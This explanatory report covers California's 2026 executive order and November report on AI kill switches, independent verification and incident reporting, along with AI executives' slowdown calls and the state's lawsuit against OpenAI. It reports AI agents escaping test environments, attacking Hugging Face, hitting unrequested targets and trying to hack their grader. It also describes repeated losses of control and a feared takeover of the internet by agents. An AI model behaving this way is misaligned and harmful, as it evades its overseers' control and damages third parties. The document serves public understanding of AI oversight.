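# Responses to California's September 2026 order on AI kill switches and audits

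## What the order directs and what it has produced

On 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which gave the state's Government Operations Agency two months to recommend ways to tighten California's oversight of frontier models. These are the most capable general-purpose AI models, which state law defines by the computing power used to train them. The ideas for study included auditors stationed inside AI companies and a "kill switch", a way to shut a model down in an emergency. The agency's report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", came out on 18 November. It largely backs the measures listed in the order and adds several more, and Newsom has presented it as a blueprint for legislation.

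Read strictly, the order only requests a study and sets deadlines for agencies under the governor, but its timing and Newsom's political position gave companies, advocates and political rivals reason to respond. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, a story for the nonprofit news site CalMatters, traced the order to a series of incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments and attacked other companies' websites. A week before the order, several industry leaders had endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. Newsom had also vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that included a shutdown requirement, and is a likely candidate for president in 2028.

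In the order's "whereas" clauses, which set out its reasons, Newsom says that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in California and blames the President and congressional leaders for the lack of federal action. The Governor of California's press release of the same day, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), adds that no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, and urges Congress to adopt California's rules or at least treat them as a minimum.

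### Three laws underneath the order

Before the order, California already regulated frontier developers, the companies that train frontier models, under SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025 and which took effect in 2026. The law's heavier duties apply to large developers, which the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes as generally those with substantial annual revenue. Each large developer must publish a safety framework every year describing how it governs itself, how its practice aligns with recognised risk-management standards, and how it identifies, assesses and reduces major risks. The company must then comply with its own framework, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The attorney general can seek civil penalties if it does not.

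SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The usual deadline is 15 days, according to the California Assembly analysis of the bill. If a developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, according to the codified text on the legal database Counsel Stack. The law exempts the reports from California's public-records act.

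GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace first published on 10 November, explains the thinking behind this arrangement. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, SB 53 leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. Legislators hoped to learn from that evidence what later laws should contain. But SB 53 does not require companies to let independent experts verify their frameworks, and a government office with far fewer specialists than a company is not in a strong position to find weaknesses in the company's technical documents.

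Two laws from September 2026 partly provide for the independent experts. Newsom signed the first, SB 813 by Senator Jerry McNerney, on 9 September. The version on GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *SB 813* (2026), is 1,669 words long. The law has the state certify independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies with enough technical expertise to review AI models for safety risks and recommend remedies. It establishes who may be certified but does not send anyone into a company, which is why Newsom's order lists that step among the possible changes to existing law.

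AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The two laws overlap, but Newsom's office says the verification organizations assess models for safety and risk, while the registered auditors assess whether AI systems comply with state law. Legislative analyses of the 2025 version of the bill give more detail, though later amendments may have changed some of it. The California Assembly's *AB 1405* analysis defines a "covered audit" as one that another state statute already requires, so in that form the bill ordered no audits itself. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) analysis describes a system for the public to report auditors' misconduct, and cites the Government Operations Agency's estimate that the program would cost the state $5 million to $10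 million a year.

### The order, clause by clause

The operative part of the order has three numbered instructions, and the first two are about speed. By 1 May 2027, the Government Operations Agency must develop and post the application requirements, procedures and criteria for independent verification organizations under SB 813. By 1 December 2027, it must finish the preparatory work that AB 1405 requires and start on the duties that follow from it. The order identifies this second task only by section number, but *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, which reproduces the bill text in the legislative archive AGORA, shows that the section belongs to the chapter on AI auditors.

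These dates affect most of the other proposals, which depend on certified verification organizations. An organization cannot apply for a certificate until the agency has posted the criteria. Even if the Legislature passed a law in January 2027 placing verifiers in every large lab, there might be no certified verifiers until the middle of the year or later.

The third instruction drew the responses. It directs the agency, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and national experts, to submit recommendations to the governor's office by 16 November 2026 on the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of amendments to the state's AI safety laws. The order lists four measures that the study must cover "at least", but Newsom did not commit to any of them.

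The first proposal would require all large frontier developers to embed designated independent verification organizations in their labs to carry out periodic audits and evaluations. The order does not specify who would designate these organizations, a question the agency had to return to in November. The answer matters because a company's relationship with its inspector depends on whether the company or the state chooses the inspector.

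The second would require independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must already file. The verification would follow standards that an independent verification organization had itself judged adequate. Read literally, that gives private bodies a large say over the standards as well as the verification.

The third is the kill switch. The order never defines the term and asks only about "the creation of a 'kill switch' for frontier models" whose efficacy a verification organization would check on an ongoing basis. That could mean a technical control that only the company can operate, or one that the company must operate when the state tells it to. The first is an engineering requirement and the second is a legal power over a private business, so someone could reasonably support one and oppose the other.

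The last proposal would widen the definition of a critical safety incident under SB 53 to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", events in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set. Under the order, the new definition should cover the incidents that large developers had recently reported. Newsom's office gives the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as its example. This implies that the existing definition did not cover such an attack, or at least not clearly.

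The order places no duty on AI companies. Every "shall" in it applies to the Government Operations Agency, and a closing paragraph states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the state. News coverage sometimes made this unclear. The summary above the CalMatters story said Newsom had ordered agencies to develop safety regulations, although Kuang correctly describes recommendations in the article itself. A company that welcomed the order in September was welcoming a study, which is weak evidence about whether it would accept the resulting law.

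Newsom's office added to the confusion with a press release that lists, among the proposals under consideration, a requirement that independent third parties "write safety plans" for frontier AI companies. The order itself concerns verifying plans that the companies write, not having outsiders write them, and the release summarises it accurately further down. The difference matters because under SB 53 a company writes its own framework and answers for breaking it. If outsiders wrote it, that responsibility would move elsewhere, and verifiers would be checking work that they or their competitors had drafted. Five days later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) said the third parties would "verify safety frameworks" from inside the companies. The order's text is the better guide to what Newsom directed, so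 September objections to outsiders writing safety plans apply to the press release rather than to the order.

### The November report

The second release, dated 23 September, named the four experts who would advise on the recommendations. Jason Goldman was the first White House chief digital officer and an early product leader at Google and Twitter, and sits on the board of the Center for Shared AI Prosperity. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, works on AI alignment and the design of legal and regulatory systems for AI. Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, was formerly acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Rob Reich, of Stanford University, studies the governance of frontier technology and was a senior adviser to the United States AI Safety Institute. In the release, Goldman said that whether a model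 "can be reliably shut down" is among the hardest questions in the field.

The report is formally the work of the Government Operations Agency, though press accounts tend to credit these four. The agency developed it in consultation with the expert group and the Office of Emergency Services, according to the official summary, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report is 85 pages long. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story by Khari Johnson that the Humboldt County news site republished, has the fullest public list of its contents.

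The report departs most from the order on standards. The order would have let verification organizations judge which standards were adequate. The report instead recommends that the state set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, with reference to national and international ones, and that independent bodies then test companies against them. This would also change the arrangement in SB 53, under which each company designs its own practices. Testing would cover every stage of a model from training through development to deployment, whereas the order referred to periodic audits.

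The agency also recommends that California license independent verification organizations and revoke the license of any that loses its independence or technical competence. It suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of having companies hire them, as they do now. The worry, a common one in financial auditing, is that a firm that depends on a client for its next contract will hesitate to offend it. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

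The report, however, leaves the Legislature to decide who pays the auditors and who selects them, as Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, observed. His comment appears in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favourable reactions that Newsom's office released on 19 November. The collection is a poor sample of opinion, but several contributors had read the report closely and mention details that the official summary leaves out. One proposal in the CalMatters list does seem to assume that companies will keep paying the auditors, since it would add a surcharge to those fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud for AI computing.

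On the kill switch, the report separates two things that the order had combined. Developers of large AI systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency and maintain independently verified containment protocols. Separately, the state would gain the legal power to order an immediate shutdown. Accounts of this power differ in emphasis. The Governor of California's summary describes an authority to act "in an emergency" and attaches no other condition. In the Lost Coast Outpost version, the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. A statute could take either form, and the second would be much easier for companies to accept.

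The agency recommends widening the set of reportable incidents, as Newsom had suggested, and cutting the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours. Developers now have time to investigate before they report, but under the shorter deadline they would often have to report before knowing exactly what the model did. SB 53 already partly allows for this, because developers may amend a report if they learn more.

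The report also recommends a measure that Newsom had not listed, which is to give the state power to cap recursive self-improvement. The official summary defines this as a scenario in which an AI model can design its own successor without human input. The state might set the limit high or never use the power, so Bullock overstated the recommendation when he announced that California was "BANNING" the practice. CalMatters describes the recommendation more broadly, as allowing limits on the use of AI to design AI, which would naturally include engineers who work alongside AI tools. A cap that broad could reach the daily work of a lab, while one based on the official definition would apply only once humans had dropped out of the process. A companion proposal would make developers disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI development, which would at least show the state how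 far along each of them is.

Two smaller recommendations would widen the existing law. One would extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. Under the other, a company could count as a large frontier developer based on heavy spending on AI research, whatever its revenue, according to AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes third-party auditing of frontier AI and agreed with the change. At present, a well-funded lab with little revenue could train a very powerful model without having to meet the requirements for large developers.

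### From recommendations to bills

Like the order, the report binds no company. Its proposals now go to the incoming Legislature, whose members take their seats on 7 December 2026 and can introduce bills from then on, and to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January.

In a statement that Newsom's office reprinted, Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly with the Legislature on robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Becerra said California has the country's first frontier AI safety law but not yet the strongest, and that this would begin to change in January. The pledge covers most of the report's main proposals but does not mention a cap on recursive self-improvement. Becerra left room for a cap, without endorsing one, by promising to "calibrate further where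 the evidence says we need to".

Newsom wants to get new AI measures under way before leaving office. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reported that on 1 December Newsom announced plans for another executive order the following week. The order would let state agencies begin the administrative work for AI laws that Newsom thinks could pass within a few months. Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills drawing on the report but did not name them. Wolffe points to two senators with related proposals. On 20 October, before the report existed, Josh Becker announced a bill on the "pacing" of AI development. McNerney, who wrote SB 813, has proposed state safety standards and mandatory safety evaluations.

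How soon any of this could bind a company depends a good deal on procedure. Most California bills take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them, so a bill passed in the ordinary 2027 session would normally take effect in January 2028, unless it carried an urgency clause or set its own date. According to Wolffe, a law passed in a special session could take effect immediately. Newsom suggested a special session the day before signing the September order and still called it the ideal route on 1 December, but he has so little of his term left that the decision will more likely fall to Becerra. Becerra's spokesperson did not immediately respond to CalMatters' request for comment.

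## What AI company leaders asked for before the order

In the week before Newsom signed the order, the heads of several large AI companies said publicly that AI development should slow down. These statements only partly support Newsom's description of AI chief executives as "begging for regulation". An executive can want slower development without wanting a law, or want a federal law but not a Californian one. Only Dario Amodei of Anthropic set out at any length what governments should do.

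### The incidents and a resignation

The alarm began with the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026, which involved AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. In the best-known incident, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their confined environment, connected to the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face (*Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, AFP in The Straits Times, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) adds that the agents worked as a group, attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage. Anthropic also had incidents, which Amodei calls similar but less severe.

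In early June, Anthropic called for developers to slow or suspend their work, AFP reported. In late July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. At about the same time, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

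On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and left the industry. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The Straits Times reported that Coxon had moved because Anthropic seemed the more cautious of the two, which made the resignation especially awkward for Amodei. Coxon also wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before 2030.

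*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly backed the warning and personally estimated a more than one-in-ten chance of such a catastrophe over the next decade. Such estimates reflect what some insiders believe and are weak evidence of the real odds, but they had a political effect. A Norwegian news agency report, Teknisk Ukeblad's *California-guvernøren krever nødknapp for KI*, traces the whole September debate to warnings from two Anthropic developers, presumably Coxon and Hubinger.

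### Amodei's call for a slowdown

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), described it as a call for a global slowdown of AI development. That is a fair summary, though Amodei asks for something more limited and attaches conditions to most of his requests.

It was also a change of mind for Amodei, who in January 2026 had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued then that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and nobody could persuade them to do otherwise.

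Amodei gives two reasons for thinking differently by September. The first, he writes, is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. The second is the Hugging Face attack. He fears that within six to twelve months, a group of agents just as badly behaved but more capable could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation to support this.

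Amodei also explains why he thinks a slowdown would be useful now but made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or mount cyberattacks, so researchers could not have learned much about such behaviour by studying them. Researchers can study it in current models. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

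He says that "the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" should slow, but that this does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take adequate time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The essay's outline gives no figure for what pace would be too fast.

The plan has three steps, with a different party responsible for each:

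1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check that the company keeps to its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the training processes behind them. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Some forms of coordination are legally difficult, Amodei notes, and would need government support.
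3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", with attention to how anyone would verify compliance.

So the January objection remains as the third step. Amodei acknowledges that some steps may be much harder to achieve than others, and says the steps need not happen strictly in order.

Anthropic's only immediate commitment was to admit evaluators. It did not promise to slow its own development if others carried on. Its reason, given earlier, was that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that was missing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the essay, quotes this remark from the newsletter The Deep View. Amodei also says that a coordinated strategy would let companies do the safety work without giving up commercial advantage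 or the American lead in AI.

The outline gives little detail on enforcement. Governments would make other companies accept evaluators and would support the agreement between companies in some unspecified way, but Amodei's summary of the steps doesn't name a regulator or include a penalty for a company that goes too fast.

### Who agreed, and with what

Altman answered on X the same day. His post, reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), opens, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Altman said the subject had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea", and promised that OpenAI would have them too. He had already told OpenAI staff that the company was open to slowing down, according to a Bloomberg report that Slashdot notes came out hours before his rival's essay.

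Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, also quickly said he agreed with Amodei's assessment, according to another AFP report, *Anthropic boss Amodei calls for AI slowdown* (Hürriyet Daily News). *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post of 14 September, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had agreed in public by Saturday night and lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who said yes. These accounts summarise the three men's statements without quoting them, and do not establish whether any of them endorsed outside evaluators or legal limits, or just the general sentiment.

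Not everyone agreed. Parekh reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dissented two days before the essay, so he cannot have been responding to Amodei's plan. He was presumably objecting to earlier talk of a slowdown.

Amodei and Altman clearly support slower development, and the other three are reported to support it. Two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have made commitments on outside evaluators. On regulation, Amodei asks governments to compel other companies, but Altman's post describes what OpenAI will do and does not mention any law. In July, too, Altman had spoken of a voluntary slowdown.

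In these statements, AI company leaders did not specifically ask for state regulation. Altman's post does not mention California or any other state. Amodei's three steps refer to "governments" in general and to the US government in the international step, and the July petition was addressed to Washington. The statements do not oppose a state law, but they cannot be cited as support for one.

### Amodei's plan beside the order

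Some of the order's proposals nonetheless look much like what Amodei had requested six days earlier. The table compares each of the order's four proposals with the closest match in his three steps, then lists his requests that the order leaves out.

| Proposal in the order | Closest request from Amodei | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers must embed designated verification organizations for periodic audits and evaluations | Outside evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access, which governments should require of other companies | Match; Amodei goes further on access, the order on state involvement |
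| Independent verification of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments | Evaluators check that companies keep to their safety practices and commitments | Partial match; the order goes further |
| A kill switch whose efficacy a verification organization checks | None | Absent from Amodei's steps |
| A wider legal definition of a critical safety incident | Evaluators report incidents | Partial match; the order goes further |
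| None | Limits on the rate of AI progress | Absent from the order |
| None | Coordination between companies and between governments | Absent from the order |

The first row shows the closest agreement. Amodei's evaluators would be present all the time and would examine training processes as well as completed models, whereas the order refers to periodic audits. The order is stricter about who can be an evaluator, because SB 813 requires a verification organization to have a certificate from the state. METR, which Amodei suggests as an example, would have to apply for one.

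Amodei's essay supplies a good argument for the order's second proposal, on verifying documents. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes his remark that Anthropic's published risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei would have companies agree on standards together, whereas the order left them to verification organizations and the November report to the state.

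None of the three steps includes a kill switch, either as a technical control or as a legal power. Amodei had come closer in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he argued that frontier models, like aircraft, should have to pass technical testing and audits, and that a model which fell short of high safety standards should not be released, or should be withdrawn. Withdrawing a model that has failed a test is not the same as shutting one down in an emergency, but a government that can do the first is partway to being able to do the second. By Parekh's account, the US government intervened also in June, pulling Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. It is unclear why Amodei left shutdown out of the September steps, and the omission does not show that he opposed it.

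Amodei's outline calls for evaluators to report incidents but doesn't specify to whom, so a company could comply even if its evaluators reported only to its own board. The order would change what companies must tell the state, so that an attack like the one on Hugging Face clearly counts as a reportable incident.

The largest gap is in the last two rows. Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key step toward verifying any promise to slow down. The order took up the evaluators but not the slowdown. This may be partly because a state cannot negotiate with foreign governments, but nothing obvious prevented Newsom from asking the agency to study a speed limit. The November report later moved in that direction by proposing a power to cap recursive self-improvement.

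### Newsom's phrase and the German coverage

The order's recitals justify it by citing the concentration of AI companies in California and the lack of federal action. The "begging for regulation" line adds a different argument, that these companies want what the governor is offering. Newsom was not always careful in describing that offer. In a post on X that Teknisk Ukeblad translates, he said the order would speed up both independent oversight and the development of an emergency button. The order only asks for a study of such a button, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) correctly reported.

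German-language coverage also mentioned the executives' warnings alongside the order, in milder terms than Newsom's. ntv's *Kalifornien plant "kill switch" für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), published on 18 September, said that even the heads of large US AI companies see dangers in the technology's rapid development, that President Trump nevertheless rejects regulation, and that California now intends to act alone. The next day, the Austrian news agency APA reported in News.at's *Kalifornien könnte Notschalter für KI vorschreiben* (2026) that Amodei and others had called for slower development of advanced AI and stronger oversight. It also mentioned an open letter in which dozens of prominent experts, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, urged the leading labs to give independent overseers the kind of access to systems that senior managers have.

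The public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk kept to the order itself in its headline and lead. Its *Kalifornien prüft "Notschalter" für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), also from 18 September, says that Newsom is pushing to regulate AI and is having emergency shutdown systems examined. "Prüft" (is examining) is closer to the order's text than ntv's "plant" (is planning). APA and the regional newspaper version, Rhein-Zeitung's *Kalifornien könnte Notschalter für KI vorschreiben* (2026), used "could require", which accurately describes where the study might lead.

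"Seeing dangers" and "calling for stronger oversight" are both defensible summaries of what the leaders said, but "begging for regulation" is harder to defend. Apart from its tone, the phrase fits Amodei, who wanted governments to impose evaluators on his competitors and had asked for mandatory testing in June. In November he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The phrase overstates Altman's position that week, which was agreement plus a voluntary commitment. The reports that Musk, Hassabis and Nadella agreed do not show whether it fits them. Newsom used the plural, but only Amodei's case is well documented, and it does not include a request for California to do the regulating.

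In Parekh's reading of the weekend, which is more generous to Newsom, the companies offered to slow themselves down and asked government to make the slowdown binding on everyone. That describes Amodei's plan well, but Altman, at least, proposed rather less in his post.

### Doubts about the leaders' motives

Critics saw a commercial motive for Amodei to want regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published the day before Newsom signed the order, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". The regulation he favoured was also unlikely to cost Anthropic much, since it would require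 competitors to adopt testing and auditing that the company already did.

Trent argues more bluntly that slowing frontier development protects the companies already at the frontier. The endorsements from Altman and Musk suggest that the plan would not benefit Anthropic alone, because companies rarely support a plan designed to keep them behind a rival. But the endorsements are quite consistent with a plan that protects all the leading companies from newcomers.

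Competitors who agree to limit the pace of their products risk breaking antitrust law, which exists to stop rivals from restricting output together. The large AI companies had asked for an exemption from that law. In October, after the order, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they still proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides leadership.

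Karpf's most useful objection concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei cites banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it, backed by the threat of severe fines. Evaluators invited by the company are in a weaker position, and Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. He also asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so evaluators earning a fraction of that would eventually apply to work there, and paying them similar salaries would make them depend on the same funders as the company. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check on it, and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority METR has.

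The essay anticipates some of this criticism. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of hype and regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own interests. He answers that the company has tried to put "prudence over profit", which is only an assertion. His better answer is that Anthropic accepted evaluators before any law required them and asked governments to make the practice compulsory for others. This partly answers Karpf's point about banks, but it does not address the problem of who pays the evaluators. Neither does the order's first proposal, which would make them mandatory.

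Downes was also unsure, regardless of anyone's motives, whether the proposed measures address the danger Amodei describes, which is a group of agents capable of taking over the internet within a year. Evaluators with desks at Anthropic might notice a dangerous model earlier than outsiders would. In Amodei's outline they can verify, report and help to assess, but have no stated power to stop anything.

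## Responses from Anthropic, OpenAI and other frontier developers

In September several AI executives backed a slowdown in general terms. The order and the November report then made specific proposals, which the executives' companies have mostly neither accepted nor rejected in public. Anthropic's brief remark on the November report is the only known corporate statement on either document.

The table lists the responses found from six companies and notes which of them agreed in December to hire an outside auditor under a White House programme. "None found" does not rule out a response, since a company may have answered a single reporter or spoken privately to the governor's staff. A company that kept quiet may have done so because it objects to the order, agrees with it or was told by its lawyers to wait.

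| Company | On the order (September and October) | On the November report | Outside auditor by 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None found | Encouraged that it advances discussion of independent evaluation (Tino Cuéllar, 18 November) | Agreed |
| OpenAI | None found | None found from the company | Agreed |
| Google | None found | None found | Agreed |
| Meta | None found | None found | Agreed |
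| Microsoft | None found | None found | Not among the six companies named |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | None found | None found | Agreed |

The declined comments on record concern an AI order that Governor Newsom issued in the spring, not the September order. Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) reported in April that Google and Anthropic declined to comment on the spring order, while OpenAI was "glad to see Governor Newsom continuing to lead on AI". OpenAI has therefore been willing to praise a Newsom order, but one example is thin evidence for any conclusion about September.

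### Anthropic

On the day the November report came out, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged that the report had advanced discussion of topics such as independent evaluation, according to the CalMatters story in Lost Coast Outpost. Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, helped lead the expert group whose 2025 report for Newsom informed SB 53.

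Cuéllar approved of the topic of independent evaluation without committing Anthropic to any particular version of the recommendation. This part of the report would also require the least change from Anthropic, which had promised in September to admit outside evaluators and wanted governments to require the same of its competitors. His remark leaves open the harder questions of whether the state should license evaluators and whether it should assign them to companies instead of letting companies choose.

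It also does not mention state shutdown authority. The closest indication of Anthropic's view is Amodei's June argument for withdrawing models that fail safety tests, but the state might have to issue an emergency order before any tests were run. Even if Anthropic agreed in principle, much would remain to be negotiated, because Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) describes the proposed mechanism as several layers of intervention, with no single on-off switch.

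The remark also does not mention the proposed power to cap recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's earlier statements give reasons both for and against such a cap. Amodei's September case for a slowdown rested largely on AI's growing role in building its successors, so a cap ought to appeal to him. But a Californian cap would bind developers within the state's reach and not foreign labs, which is close to the situation he warned about in January.

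### OpenAI

OpenAI published its most relevant policy statement two months before the order. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane, Cuéllar's counterpart at OpenAI, described "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar safeguards while the federal government builds towards a national standard (Lehane, 2026). He said frontier safety legislation in California, New York and Illinois was helping to create a common baseline.

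In July, OpenAI was content with state laws, at least when they resembled each other and led to a federal one. The November proposals fit that position less well, because powers to shut models down and to cap recursive self-improvement would probably take California well past the common baseline, unless other states followed. Lehane's article is compatible with OpenAI either treating the stricter law as the next baseline or arguing for a milder federal law to replace it.

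Jason Wolfe, who has worked at OpenAI on its Model Spec, the document that describes how the company's models should behave, has been much warmer than the company. In a post that Newsom's office included in its collection of reactions, without giving his employer, Wolfe wrote, "I personally strongly support many of the ideas in this report", called for urgent action and promised to advocate for the proposals. He was speaking for himself, so the post does not show what OpenAI's lobbyists will say in January. It is still a more definite endorsement than anything known from a frontier developer. Newsom's office would presumably have put an outright endorsement from one of the companies near the top of the collection, but it gave that space to advocates and policy researchers.

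In an August article quoted by Newsweek, OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and said that capable agents could now get around technical controls and "take dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI does not conclude in that passage that someone outside the company should be able to intervene, though a reader could.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

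On 16 November, two days before the November report appeared, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, giving the company a strong reason to be careful about what it said to California. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards.

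The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents acting together. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. Bonta argues that the attack was not a freak event, alleging that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but omits or removes them during training and experiments. He also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers.

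The complaint also alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents they knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

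OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned behaviour since the attack. In a fuller version of the statement quoted by Smalley, OpenAI said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published a separate independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened the safeguards on its research systems and created a framework for disclosing misalignment. It also promised to work with Bonta's office on "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry".

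The complaint about being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic's agents had also escaped from tests. But Bonta's case rests partly on what OpenAI told the public about its own precautions, and other labs' problems do not affect whether those statements were true. The last part of the reply, which calls for standards "for the entire industry", suggests that OpenAI might well prefer a statute covering all its rivals to a lawsuit covering only itself. However, OpenAI does not specify who should write or enforce such standards, and its reply should not be read as an answer to the November report.

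The suit also shows how much California can already do without new legislation, and how slowly. Bonta relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, neither of which is about AI. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up its profits from them, and he seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total would be far larger if the court counted each person the company had misled as a violation.

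A court order is probably the bigger threat. A judge who found a public nuisance could forbid OpenAI to test certain models without proper containment. But Bonta filed nearly four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and a contested case can take years. The November report would let the state act within hours, without first persuading a judge that the company had broken the law, so a company might fear the report more.

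OpenAI's voluntary disclosure framework and the November proposals overlap on incident reporting, but the voluntary framework lets OpenAI decide which incidents count. Under a wider statutory definition, a company in OpenAI's position would have to report any loss-of-control incident that met the definition, whether or not it thought the incident worth disclosing. Most reports would fall under the proposed 48-hour deadline, but the 24-hour limit for "imminent catastrophic risks" would stay, as Newsweek notes. Both deadlines depend on the company's monitoring to detect incidents, so neither would have helped much in July if OpenAI really did not know about the attack until its victim called.

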